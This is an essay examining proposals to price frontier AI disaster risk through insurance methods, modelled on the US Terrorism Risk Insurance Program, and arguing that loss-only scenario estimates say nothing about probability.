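Insurers often have to price events they have never seen, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks governments could use this skill for AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) takes the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program as its model. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the program to estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud-computing provider with malware. Estimated losses for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

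But the Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose if the attack happened, not how likely it is. In the simplest insurance model, the expected yearly loss is

λ × E[Z],

where λ is the average number of disasters per year and E[Z] is the average loss from each. The exercise provides an estimate of Z for one scenario and nothing about λ. A loss of $240 billion has an expected cost of $24 million a year if the disaster happens once in 10,000 years, and $2.4 billion if it happens once in 100.

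An earlier design by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would fill this gap by having one group invent detailed AI disasters and a separate group of insurance experts estimate their probabilities and costs. They think inventing the disasters is as important as making the estimates. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With frontier AI, people cannot even complete the list. Each new scenario adds an event to it, so that someone can at least prepare for that event.

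Carpenter and his co-authors argue in the 2026 essay that pricing would also calm exaggerated fears, because it gives less weight to the least plausible disasters. That would be true of the 2025 design, but not of an exercise that estimates only how large the losses would be, because even an absurd scenario can have a very large and carefully calculated cost.

The probabilities may be no better than the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when modellers first tried to estimate terrorism risk, Washington's chief insurance regulator complained that they had too little data to predict human behaviour. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, but that a thriving market exists today. However, the federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level, so the market's success doesn't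 prove that insurers can price the worst attacks.

Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. This gives insurers a stronger incentive to judge the risk well than a fee gives an evaluator, but only for losses that an insurer could pay. An insurer with $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or ends civilisation, so it has no financial reason to charge more for covering the second.

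For smaller disasters, an estimate of the loss can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a disaster would cause a $240 billion loss, and a backup system costing $10 million a year would prevent a tenth of it. The system is worth having if the annual probability of the disaster is greater than 1 in 2,400. Officials would then need to judge only whether the probability is above that threshold, and they could explain to the companies that pay for the backup how they calculated the threshold.
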